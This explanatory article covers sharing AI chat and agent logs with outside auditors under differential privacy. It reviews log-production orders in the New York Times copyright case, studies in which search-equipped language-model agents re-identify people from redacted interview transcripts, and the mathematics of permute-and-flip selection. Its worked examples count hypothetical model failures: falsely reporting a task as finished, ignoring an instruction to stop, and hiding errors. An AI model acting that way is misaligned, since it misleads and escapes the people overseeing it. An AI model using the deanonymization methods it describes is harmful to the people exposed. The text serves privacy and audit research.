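# Sharing chat and agent logs with outside auditors under differential privacy: can permute-and-flip selection make it practical?

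## Why auditors want logs, why masking names is not enough, and what differential privacy promises

Companies that run AI models store what people type, what the models answer and, increasingly, what the models do as agents with access to files, web pages and programs. Auditors from outside the company want to study these records to examine how the models behave, but the records are full of personal information. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing something about a set of records while limiting what anyone can learn about any single record. It works by adding a known amount of randomness. Permute-and-flip is one way to do this. It picks one output at random from a list of candidates, favouring the better ones. In March 2026 researchers published a method for running permute-and-flip over lists far too long to write out, such as all possible sequences of a given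 length, so it could in principle work on text. Its usefulness depends on what the auditor needs to learn and how much randomness the protection requires.

### What a log contains and what auditors look for in it

A log is the stored record of a conversation with a model or of an agent's run. A chat log holds the user's messages and the model's replies in order, usually with a date, the model's version and any files the user attached. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) listed intimate letters to partners, questions about immigration status, personal finances and investigative journalism among the things people bring to ChatGPT.

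An agent trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's steps: messages, tool calls (instructions to run a program, open a page or send an email), the arguments of each call and the results. When a woman types one sentence asking an agent to find an evening for dinner with her sister, the trajectory then records her calendar, her sister's address and perhaps a page of messages from people who have never used the product. A coding agent's trajectory can contain a firm's source code and passwords.

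Auditors read logs to find out how common a harm is and to establish what happened in a particular case. These two tasks require different things from the data.

An auditor estimating how often a harm occurs needs many logs, though no single log matters much. If a share p of all logs shows the harm and the auditor examines n logs chosen at random, about np of them will be cases, and the relative standard error of the estimated rate will be about 1/√(np). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 cases. In the copyright suit that the New York Times and other publishers have brought against OpenAI, the publishers and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations bear on their works. At the lower rate, an auditor would need about ten million logs to find 100 cases.

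Investigating an incident requires one log, or a handful, with the exact wording and order of steps, including what the user asked, which tool the agent called next, and whether the model reported the error or hid it. Courts already treat chat logs as this kind of evidence, though so far mostly about the user. A Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*. In one case, Florida police said that a man's conversations with ChatGPT made his threats against a former girlfriend more credible. If someone had randomly altered a few words of those conversations, they would have been worth very little as evidence.

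### The present demand for access

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the commitments on the White House's list mentions logs, so each auditor will have to negotiate what it may read.

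European law gives some researchers a firmer claim to internal data. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request it from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks. The European Commission's detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Applicants must show that they can keep personal data safe. Article 40 applies only to services the Commission has designated, so it covers a chatbot's logs only if the chatbot is such a service or part of one.

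The largest transfer of logs so far came from the New York Times case. The publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations to see how often the model reproduces their articles. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion logs, and the parties ended up with 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that this was a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. It excluded business customers and customers of the API, the interface other firms' software uses to call the model. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the matches. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead ordered it to hand over the whole de-identified sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court found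 three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order that governs how the parties may use the material.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter against regurgitating protected texts (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The parties still had to discuss privacy guardrails for that batch (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026). At the start of November 2026 the publishers were waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

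The dispute over who runs the search would arise in any audit. Data Privacy and Security Insider observes that if the developer searches and reports the matches, the other side cannot check that the search was complete or test a different hypothesis. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. An auditor who receives only summaries and counts from the developer has the same problem, and so has reason to want the records themselves.

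### Why masked transcripts still identify people

The court's order relies on de-identification, as does most existing practice. Software such as Microsoft's Presidio searches text for names, email addresses, dates and other identifying details and masks them. OpenAI told the court that its process removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers, but was not designed to remove material that is private without being identifying, such as source code, medical details or trading strategies. The company also pointed to AOL, which in 2006 released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names; two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI was fighting disclosure, so it had a strong incentive to stress the weaknesses of de-identification.

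In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. The contractors see no usernames. OpenAI said that it tries to remove personal information before the prompts reach them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through, even though the admission did not help it. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) noted that, under a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court, the company that collects the data is responsible for telling users. Outside auditors would be one more group reading conversations that had been through the same kind of filtering.

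A combination of ordinary details usually gives a person away in a long text, so stray names are the smaller part of the problem. Language-model agents with web search can now look such combinations up cheaply. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed this on a set of 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which Anthropic had conducted with an AI interviewer and published in December 2025 with some details redacted. Li took the 125 interviews with scientists, each of which opens with a request to describe a recent research project. A language model flagged 24 of them as discussing at least one published work. For each of the 24, a second model searched the web for publications that fitted the description and rated its confidence in every match. Li repeated the search until no new match got the top rating. Seven interviews had a top-rated match, and Li checked all seven by hand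 and accepted six, which is a quarter of those attempted and about 5% of the 125. Some of the six works were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That consent may be enough for people who expected their interviews to be published, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT users, whose logs a court or regulator may one day inspect.

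Scientists who describe their own papers are unusually easy to identify. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%). The number they missed is unknown because the published data don't include true identities. To test the attack against known answers, they generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The five strongest model configurations identified the right person in 47% to 48% of these interviews. Three open-weight models did so in 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

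Wen and Li then tested masking on 143 of these transcripts, in all of which at least one attacker configuration had already identified the person. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters. At least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of the transcripts, and average accuracy across twelve configurations fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34.2%, but several of the attacking models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and relied on the details that remained. Everyone in the sample has a public footprint online, so these figures do not estimate the risk to an average user, but they are good evidence that masking does little to protect a person who can be found at all.

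Heavier rewriting helps, but it loses some useful content. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, took 53 of the Anthropic interviews for which an attack had produced verifiable evidence of identity, rewrote them in several ways and had three search agents try to identify the speakers from the rewritten versions. To measure how much useful content survived, they used 4,758 facts, each pairing something about the speaker with something the speaker said. They then calculated the share that a judging model could still recover.

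| Treatment of the 53 transcripts | Re-identified, lowest to highest of three attackers | Useful content recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (masks named entities) | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Earlier language-model anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the new method, with search-informed masking | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| DP-MLM, epsilon 10 per token | 0 | 0.0% |
| DP-MLM, epsilon 140 per token | 4–10 | 59.3% |

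AURA uses a search agent to find details that could identify the speaker, then masks and rewrites those passages. It has the best record of the methods here that leave the text useful, but it has no formal guarantee, and Li and colleagues state that their results do not establish protection against future models. This matters because a log cannot be recalled once it is released, and the models that can search for its author improve every few months. DP-MLM, which replaces words at random under differential privacy, has a formal guarantee, but at the strict setting it destroyed everything the judge was looking for.

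### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy makes no list of dangerous details and no assumption about the attacker's tools. It is a property of the procedure that produces the release. Start with a privacy unit, the piece of data to protect, which may be a single token (the word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit), a conversation or everything from one person. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one such unit. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

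$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The condition holds for every pair, so it also holds with D and D′ swapped. Whatever the auditor receives would have been almost as likely, up to the factor e^ε, if the protected unit had been different.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The factor e^ε is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. If δ is zero and an observer already knows the rest of the data, Bayes' rule implies that seeing the output can multiply the observer's odds on any claim about the protected unit by at most this factor. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a certain log mentions an illness. The output can raise that estimate to at most 0.27% at ε = 1, 13% at ε = 5 and 96% at ε = 10, so an ε of 10 gives hardly any protection.

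Delta allows a small probability that the bound fails, and it has to be very small. A procedure that publishes each log in full with probability δ, and otherwise withholds it, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 20 million logs and δ at one in a million, it would expose about 20 of them. Practitioners therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of units.

How much randomness a given ε requires depends on sensitivity, the most that a quantity can change when one unit changes. For a number f computed from the data, this is

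$$\Delta=\max_{D,\,D'\ \text{neighbours}}|f(D)-f(D')| .$$

A count of conversations in which a model gave dangerous advice has sensitivity 1 if the unit is a conversation, because changing one conversation changes the count by at most one. The Laplace mechanism, the standard way to publish such a count, adds noise from a two-sided exponential distribution with scale Δ/ε and satisfies the definition with δ = 0. The average length of a conversation is much more sensitive, because one very long conversation can change it a lot. The usual remedy is to cap each length before averaging.

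Two further properties explain why the definition has become standard. The first is post-processing: anything computed from the output, without going back to the raw data, has the same privacy guarantee as the output. This guarantee holds whether the reader is a person working by hand or a future search agent with access to every public web page. Masking lacks this property, so its measured protection shrinks as attackers improve.

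The other is composition. Two releases from the same data with parameters (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). Privacy loss adds up, so a developer who answers an auditor's questions one after another is spending from a budget. For many small releases a sharper bound exists. A run of k releases at ε each, for any additional δ′ > 0, has a total epsilon of at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

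For a hundred releases at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total ε of 10, and this formula gives about 6.3 when δ′ is one in a million.

The epsilon in the DP-MLM rows of the table applies to each token, so it also adds up across a text. An interview with 800 words of answers, rewritten at ε = 10 per token, has a total epsilon of about 8,000, and e^8,000 is too large to be a useful bound. The three attackers still identified nobody, because the rewriting had wrecked the text. Their failure does not give the assurance about later attackers that a small total epsilon would.

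Differential privacy does not prevent people from using general facts to make inferences about individuals. If an audit shows that nearly all users of a medical assistant ask it about diabetes, anyone who learns that a neighbour uses the assistant can guess that the neighbour asks about diabetes too. The guess would have been just as good without the neighbour's logs in the data, and differential privacy limits only what those logs add to what others can infer.

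### One yes-or-no answer at epsilon 1

Suppose the developer wants to tell an auditor, with ε = 1, whether a particular conversation mentions an illness. Randomised response, which survey researchers devised in the 1960s for embarrassing questions, reports the true answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, and the opposite answer with probability 26.9%. A "yes" is then 0.731/0.269 ≈ 2.718 times as likely if the conversation mentions an illness as if it does not. That ratio is exactly e¹, the largest that ε = 1 allows when δ is zero.

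What the auditor may conclude depends on what the auditor believed before:

| Belief beforehand that the true answer is yes | After seeing "yes" | After seeing "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 23% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 90% | 96% | 77% |

The person can always say, truthfully, that the coin may have produced the answer. That defence weakens if the developer answers repeatedly about the same conversation, with fresh randomness each time. After nine answers, an auditor who goes with the majority will be right 93% of the time, and the total epsilon, by composition, will be 9. A developer can avoid this by randomising once and storing the result.

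Over many conversations the noise averages out, because the auditor knows how much of it there is. If a fraction y of the reported answers is "yes", an unbiased estimate of the true fraction is

$$\hat p=\frac{y-0.269}{0.731-0.269}.$$

If 10% of 10,000 conversations truly mention an illness, about 31.5% of the reports will be "yes". The formula converts that share to an estimate of 10%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. The auditor learns the rate fairly well but almost nothing about any one conversation.

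### Local and central release

Randomising every log by itself, as in this example, is called local release. In central release, the developer computes one private output from many people's logs, for instance by counting the true answers and adding Laplace noise to the total. Central release is far more accurate for rare events. If 200 of 20 million conversations show some harm, which is the lower of the two rates in the copyright case, then 95% of the time central release at ε = 1 gives the auditor a figure between 197 and 203. The added noise is much smaller than the sampling error, which is about 14. Local release at the same ε gives an estimate with a standard error of about 4,300, which is far too large to detect 200 cases.

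Local release gives the auditor a record for every log, which the auditor can sort, compare and search without asking the developer to run each query. Under central release, the auditor has to trust that the developer counted honestly and labeled "harm" well, which the publishers in New York refused to do. Local release is usually justified on the grounds that people need not trust whoever collects the data, but that matters little here because the developer already holds the raw logs. Users are protected only from the auditor and anyone the auditor's copy reaches.

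Both forms limit how accurately an auditor can judge a single log. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an auditor who starts from even odds can be right at most 73% of the time about whether a given log contains a harm, whatever the procedure. Being right 99% of the time requires an ε of at least 4.6, and that covers only one yes-or-no answer about one log.

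## How permute-and-flip picks one output from a short list

Adding noise is a sensible way to protect a numerical answer. But the answer to many of an auditor's questions is an item from a list, such as the most common failure or the model version that produces it most often. The developer then has to pick one item without revealing what any single conversation contains, a task computer scientists call private selection.

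Suppose an auditor asks which of three failures occurs most often in a set of logs. The model invented a citation in 12 conversations, falsely reported that it had finished a task in 11, and ignored an instruction to stop in 10. One conversation can count towards more than one failure. Always naming the most common failure would break the privacy guarantee. An observer might know every conversation but one, and know that without it the counts are 11, 11 and 10, with ties going to false reports. If the developer names invented citations, the observer can be certain that the remaining conversation contains one.

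In general, each candidate r on a public list of n candidates has a score q_r computed from the logs. Higher scores are better, and q* is the best score. The error of a selection is q* minus the score of the selected candidate. Δ is again the sensitivity, here the largest possible change in any candidate's score. It is 1 for these counts if the privacy unit is a conversation. According to *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity* (2024), the earlier extensions of the standard selection rules all relied on this worst-case value.

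The developer could instead publish every score with noise and let the auditor pick the largest, but then the privacy budget has to cover all the scores. *Nearly-Optimal Private Selection via Gaussian Mechanism* (Leeman and Manurangsi, 2025) puts the error of that approach at roughly the square root of the number of candidates. The error of a rule that releases only the winner grows with the logarithm of that number.

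### The exponential mechanism

The standard rule of this kind is the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). It picks candidate r with probability

$$\Pr[r]=\frac{e^{\varepsilon q_r/(2\Delta)}}{\sum_{s} e^{\varepsilon q_s/(2\Delta)}} .$$

Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. So counts of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as scores of 0, −1 and −2. At ε = 2 and Δ = 1, the three weights are 1, e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻² = 0.135. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

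The exponent contains a 2 because changing one conversation can raise one candidate's score by Δ and lower the others by Δ, which changes the gap between them by 2Δ. If a change can only move the scores in one direction, the same rule has half the privacy loss. This happens, for instance, when the scores are counts and neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one conversation.

### Permute-and-flip step by step

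McKenna and Sheldon (2020), in *Permute-and-Flip*, proposed a replacement that takes the same inputs:

1. Compute all the scores and find the best one, q*.
2. Put the candidates in random order.
3. Take the next candidate r and accept it with probability

$$p_r=\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,(q_r-q^*)}{2\Delta}\right).$$

4. If r is accepted, output it and stop. Otherwise discard it and return to step 3.

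The procedure always produces an output, because the best candidate is accepted with probability 1. A weaker candidate can win only if it comes before the best one in the random order and passes its coin flip.

In the example the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. The three failures can come in six equally likely orders, and each order gives every failure a definite chance of winning:

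| Order of visits | Invented citation | False report | Ignored stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation first (two orders) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Report, citation, stop | 0.632 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Report, stop, citation | 0.547 | 0.368 | 0.086 |
| Stop, citation, report | 0.865 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Stop, report, citation | 0.547 | 0.318 | 0.135 |
| **Permute-and-flip: average of all six** | 0.765 | 0.176 | 0.059 |
| **Exponential mechanism** | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

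Permute-and-flip picks the true leader about 77% of the time, compared with 67% for the exponential mechanism. Its expected error is 0.176 × 1 + 0.059 × 2 ≈ 0.29 conversations. The exponential mechanism's expected error is 0.42 conversations, which is 1.44 times as large.

### Why the selection is private

The rule can compute the true best score and use it in every coin flip without breaking the privacy guarantee. The developer never releases that score, and the guarantee only limits how much the probability of each output can change when one conversation changes.

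In McKenna and Sheldon's proof, the worst case for a candidate r is a change that raises r's score by Δ and lowers every other score by Δ. Only differences between scores matter, so this is the same as raising r's score by 2Δ and leaving the rest alone. It is therefore enough to show that such a rise multiplies r's chance of being picked by at most e^ε.

If r still scores no higher than the best other candidate after the rise, only its acceptance probability p_r changes. The random order is chosen as before, and the chance that every candidate ahead of r fails its flip stays the same. The rise of 2Δ multiplies p_r by exp(ε · 2Δ/2Δ) = e^ε, so r's chance of winning grows by the same factor.

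If r is already in the lead, its coin cannot go above 1, and a further rise helps it only by making the other candidates less likely to be accepted. Write P_r for r's chance of winning. McKenna and Sheldon's calculation for this case amounts to

$$\frac{d\ln P_r}{dq_r}=\frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta}\left(1-\frac{\prod_{s\neq r}(1-p_s)}{P_r}\right).$$

The product is the probability that all the other coins fail, so it cannot be negative. The slope is therefore never more than ε/2Δ, and a rise of 2Δ adds at most ε to the logarithm of P_r. If r starts behind and takes the lead during the rise, the limit on the slope holds both before and after it takes the lead.

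Suppose one conversation in the example that contains both an invented citation and a false report is replaced with one in which the model only ignored a stop instruction. The counts go from 12, 11 and 10 to 11, 10 and 11. Under permute-and-flip, the chance of naming ignored stops rises from 0.059 to 0.439, a factor of 7.39, which is e², the limit for ε = 2. Under the exponential mechanism, it rises from 0.090 to 0.422, a factor of 4.69. The exponential mechanism limits the change more than ε = 2 requires here, and as a result it picks weak candidates more often. McKenna and Sheldon derived permute-and-flip by asking how many of the privacy limits could hold with equality at once. Under their rule, the limit holds with equality for every candidate at least 2Δ below the best.

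The proof covers releasing only the winner's name. If the developer also told the auditor the random order, or how many candidates failed before one passed, that would be a different procedure, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Where the gain comes from

The exponential mechanism can also run as a series of coin flips. It draws a candidate at random, accepts it with the same probability p_r, and if the candidate is rejected, puts it back and draws again. This gives exactly the probabilities in the formula above. Permute-and-flip works the same way, except that it does not put rejected candidates back. A rejected candidate is probably a poor one, so it is better not to draw it again.

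Suppose there are two candidates, and let p be the acceptance probability of the worse one. Permute-and-flip selects it only if it comes first in the random order and is accepted, which has probability p/2. The exponential mechanism selects it with probability p/(1 + p), or 2/(1 + p) times as often. This ratio is close to 2 when the worse candidate scores far lower and falls to 1 when the two scores are equal.

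McKenna and Sheldon proved that permute-and-flip's expected error is never higher than the exponential mechanism's, whatever the scores. The probability of an error at or above any given threshold is never higher either. The largest improvement they observed was a factor of two, and they left open whether a larger one is possible.

In a long list of similar candidates the gain all but disappears. The table applies their formulas to lists with one best candidate and n − 1 others that are all equally far behind it:

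| Candidates | Acceptance probability of each inferior one | Exponential mechanism picks an inferior one | Permute-and-flip picks an inferior one | Ratio of expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 1.82 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 47.4% | 34.9% | 1.36 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9.1% | 4.8% | 1.88 |

When each of 999 inferior candidates has a 10% chance of acceptance, the search ends after about ten draws. It rarely draws the same candidate twice, so returning failures to the pool makes little difference. In the last row, the exponential mechanism needs about 900 draws on average and often redraws candidates that have already failed. The gain from permute-and-flip therefore depends less on the length of the list than on how many candidates have a real chance of acceptance.

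### How large the error can be

Because permute-and-flip is never worse, it inherits the exponential mechanism's error bound. For any scores, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{\varepsilon}\ln n ,$$

and the probability that the error reaches (2Δ/ε)(ln n + t) is at most e^(−t). With 1,024 candidates, ε = 1 and Δ = 1, the expected error is at most 13.9, and at least 95% of the time the error is below 20. An auditor comparing failures that occur thousands of times can ignore an error of that size. If the most common failure occurs only 15 times, the bound promises next to nothing.

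The bound is fairly tight. McKenna and Sheldon showed that the worst case for both rules is a list like those in the table, with one best candidate and all the others tied behind it. By setting the acceptance probability of the others to 1/n, they found an expected error of at least (Δ/2ε) ln n. This is a quarter of the upper bound, so no better analysis could remove the logarithm for these two rules.

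They also compared the rules on five real datasets, each divided into 1,024 bins. The two tasks were picking the fullest bin and picking the bin containing the median. They calculated the expected errors exactly from the output probabilities, so the comparison has no sampling noise. On the HEPTH dataset, the exponential mechanism's error for the fullest bin was 1.84 times that of permute-and-flip at ε = 0.04, where permute-and-flip was off by about 5.4 records on average. For the median at ε = 0.01, the ratio was 1.93. At very small ε, where neither rule is of much use, the ratio fell towards one. These lists are long, but few of their bins come close to the best, as in the last row of the table.

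Permute-and-flip almost halves the error, but a modest increase in epsilon would do the same for the exponential mechanism, because in this range the error of both rules falls roughly exponentially as epsilon grows. To match permute-and-flip on HEPTH, the exponential mechanism would have needed an epsilon 1.27 times as large for the fullest bin and 1.19 times as large for the median. Switching to permute-and-flip is useful and has no downside, but the improvement is too small to make an impractical release practical.

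### The sense in which it is optimal

McKenna and Sheldon compare permute-and-flip only with rules they call regular. A regular rule treats candidates alike apart from their scores, gives the same result if every score shifts by the same amount, and never makes a candidate less likely to win when its score rises and the others fall. These mild conditions exclude rules that do well on one dataset because they are built to favor the right answer.

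Their first result is that, when scores are whole multiples of 2Δ apart, any regular rule with a lower expected error than permute-and-flip on one set of scores must have a higher one on another. Many rules could have this property, so they proved a second result about the average expected error over all such sets of scores in which the best score is zero and none is more than a fixed number of steps below it. If ε is at least ln((3 + √5)/2), about 0.96, no regular rule with the same ε has a lower average.

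For smaller values of epsilon, researchers searched for the best possible rule by computer, which was feasible only for short lists and few steps. Permute-and-flip's average error was at most about 1.01 times the optimum, while the exponential mechanism's was up to nearly twice as large as the optimum.

These theorems do not cover the counts of 12, 11 and 10, because the counts are one apart and 2Δ is two. Permute-and-flip fills in the values between the steps smoothly, and nothing suggests that it does badly there. The average also gives every pattern of scores equal weight, but real lists may mostly follow one pattern. For lists in which very few candidates come near the best, some other selection rules have error bounds that do not grow with the length of the list.

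### The same rule as a noisy maximum

An older family of selection rules adds random noise to every score and reports the candidate with the largest total. Ding, Kifer and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism Is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* that permute-and-flip belongs to this family, with noise drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 2Δ/ε. This noise is never negative, and it exceeds x with probability exp(−εx/2Δ).

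The proof matches each coin flip in permute-and-flip to a candidate's noisy score reaching the true best score, q*. Candidate r reaches q* if its noise is at least q* − q_r, which happens with probability exp(−ε(q* − q_r)/2Δ), the same as its acceptance probability p_r. In the example, the mean noise is 1, so false reports, with a count of 11, reach 12 with probability 0.368. The best candidate always reaches q* because its noise cannot be negative, so a candidate that falls short of q* cannot have the largest noisy score.

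Both procedures then choose among the candidates that reached q*. Permute-and-flip takes whichever comes first in a random order, so each is equally likely to win. The noisy maximum takes the one whose noisy score exceeds q* by the most. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so once a noisy score has reached q*, the amount by which it exceeds q* has the same distribution however far behind the candidate started. Each candidate is therefore equally likely to exceed q* by the most, and the two procedures have identical output probabilities.

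This version also makes the error bound easy to derive. If a candidate is picked over the best one, its noise must exceed the best one's noise by at least the gap between their scores. That gap is the error, so the error is at most the largest of the n noise values minus the best candidate's noise. On average that difference is (2Δ/ε)(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is at most (2Δ/ε) ln n.

Other kinds of noise give other selection rules. Noise from the Gumbel distribution, which can be negative and has a longer right tail, gives the exponential mechanism. Exponential noise does not give the exponential mechanism, despite the similar names, and Ding and colleagues note that some sources had confused the two. Laplace noise gives a third rule, which does better than the exponential mechanism on some scores and worse on others. *Differentially Private Top-k Selection via Canonical Lipschitz Mechanism*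 (Shekelyan and Loukides, 2022) gives one privacy proof for the whole family. The essential condition is that the probability of noise above x must not fall too fast as x grows, since otherwise a small change in an output's score could make it far less likely to win. With exponential noise, this probability falls exactly as fast as the condition allows. Exponential noise also had the smallest variance of the distributions the paper considered and consistently did best in its experiments.

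Ding and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in the noisy version, the developer can release the gap between the two largest noisy scores along with the winner's name without weakening the privacy guarantee. A wide gap suggests that the winner really is ahead. Releasing the winning noisy score as well would weaken the guarantee.

Both forms need every candidate's score, so neither can run unmodified on a list too large to write out. *Differential Privacy for Symbolic Trajectories via the Permute-and-Flip Mechanism* (2026) addresses that case. Permute-and-flip also has no short formula for its output probabilities, so *Differential Privacy for Markov Chain State Trajectories* (2026) uses the exponential mechanism's accuracy results to describe how permute-and-flip behaves.

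### When the auditor asks many questions

Permute-and-flip's advantage is for a single selection. An audit may involve a hundred selections, and the exponential mechanism can then do better because its privacy losses add up more slowly. Analysts often track these losses with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which assigns each release a privacy loss ρ. These losses add up, and a total of ρ implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). For small ε, a procedure known only to satisfy ε-differential privacy must be assigned a ρ of about ε²/2. *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2025) gives a ρ of only about ε²/8 for the exponential mechanism and lists the exact value for permute-and-flip as an open problem.

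For a hundred selections at ε = 0.1 each, with δ at one in a million, the general bound on privacy loss, which applies to permute-and-flip, gives a total epsilon of about 5.8. The exponential mechanism has its own tighter bound, which gives about 2.8. For the same total, the exponential mechanism can therefore run each selection at twice the epsilon. That advantage is larger than the factor of 1.2 to 1.3 that permute-and-flip gained in the tests on HEPTH. A better analysis of permute-and-flip might narrow the difference, but until one is proved, a developer can only promise the general bound.

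The privacy library OpenDP uses exponential noise, implemented as permute-and-flip, when the user asks for plain ε-differential privacy, and Gumbel noise when the user asks for zCDP (*Report Noisy Max Mechanisms*). An auditor who wants the five most common failures in order can have the library run permute-and-flip five times, removing each winner from the list. This uses five times the epsilon of a single selection. If the order does not matter, Shekelyan and Loukides's method selects all five at once, with a smaller error for the same total epsilon.

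## Choosing among exponentially many sequences without listing them

Permute-and-flip needs a score for every candidate, which is easy when the candidates are three kinds of failure. If the developer wants to release a whole message or a sequence of agent actions, the candidates are all the sequences it could release in place of the original. There are m^n sequences of length n when each symbol has m possible values. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give about 10^94 candidates, far more than any computer could list.

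In March 2026, Benvenuti, Rao and Hale's *Differential Privacy for Symbolic Trajectories via the Permute-and-Flip Mechanism* proposed a way to avoid listing every candidate. It scores each candidate by the negative of its Hamming distance from the original, where Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences differ. Closer sequences therefore score higher, and the original has the best possible score, 0. The guarantee covers any two originals that differ in at most b positions. Changing b positions can change a Hamming distance by at most b, so the sensitivity is b. The examples below use b = 1, which makes the privacy unit a single symbol.

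### Drawing the distance first

All candidates at the same distance from the original have the same score, so they are equally likely to win. The developer can therefore choose in two steps: draw a distance d, then draw one of the sequences at that distance, each with the same chance. The number of sequences at distance d is

$$N_d=\binom{n}{d}(m-1)^d ,$$

because there are n-choose-d ways to pick the positions that change and m − 1 other symbols to put in each.

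For the word "abc" over a three-letter alphabet, there are 27 candidates: "abc" itself, six that differ from it in one position (bbc, cbc, aac, acc, aba and abb), 12 that differ in two positions and 8 that differ in all three. At ε = 2, the acceptance probabilities for distances 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, as in the example with three failures, and the probability for distance 3 is 0.050.

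| Distance from "abc" | Sequences | Acceptance probability of each | Chance of this distance, permute-and-flip | Chance of this distance, exponential mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 22.2% | 19.1% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.368 | 41.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 12 | 0.135 | 29.3% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.050 | 7.1% | 7.6% |

The original word is the most likely output, at 22.2%, while each of the six words at distance 1 has a 6.9% chance. Together, those six are more likely than the original, and the developer releases an altered word 78% of the time. If the original had been "bbc", the chance of releasing "abc" would have been 6.9% instead of 22.2%. The ratio is 3.2, well within the limit of e² ≈ 7.4.

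The developer must not reveal the distance it drew, because an auditor who learned that it was 0 would know that the released sequence is the original.

### Drawing a sequence at that distance

The second step writes the output one symbol at a time using an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each state records how many symbols the output has so far and how many of them differ from the original. Each arrow adds a symbol. The final state has n symbols and exactly d differences. The developer works backwards from the final state, counting the paths from each state to it. The probability of following an arrow is the share of the remaining paths that begin with it.

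Suppose the developer has drawn distance 2 for "abc". Twelve paths lead from the start to the end, and four of them begin with each letter, so the first letter is a, b or c with probability 1/3 each. If it is b, the output has one difference so far and four paths remain. Two of these keep the original's second letter, b, while one changes it to a and one to c. If the second letter stays b, the third must change to a or b, each equally likely. The word "bba" therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. The other eleven words at distance 2 have the same probability, including "bcc", where the calculation is 1/3 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/12.

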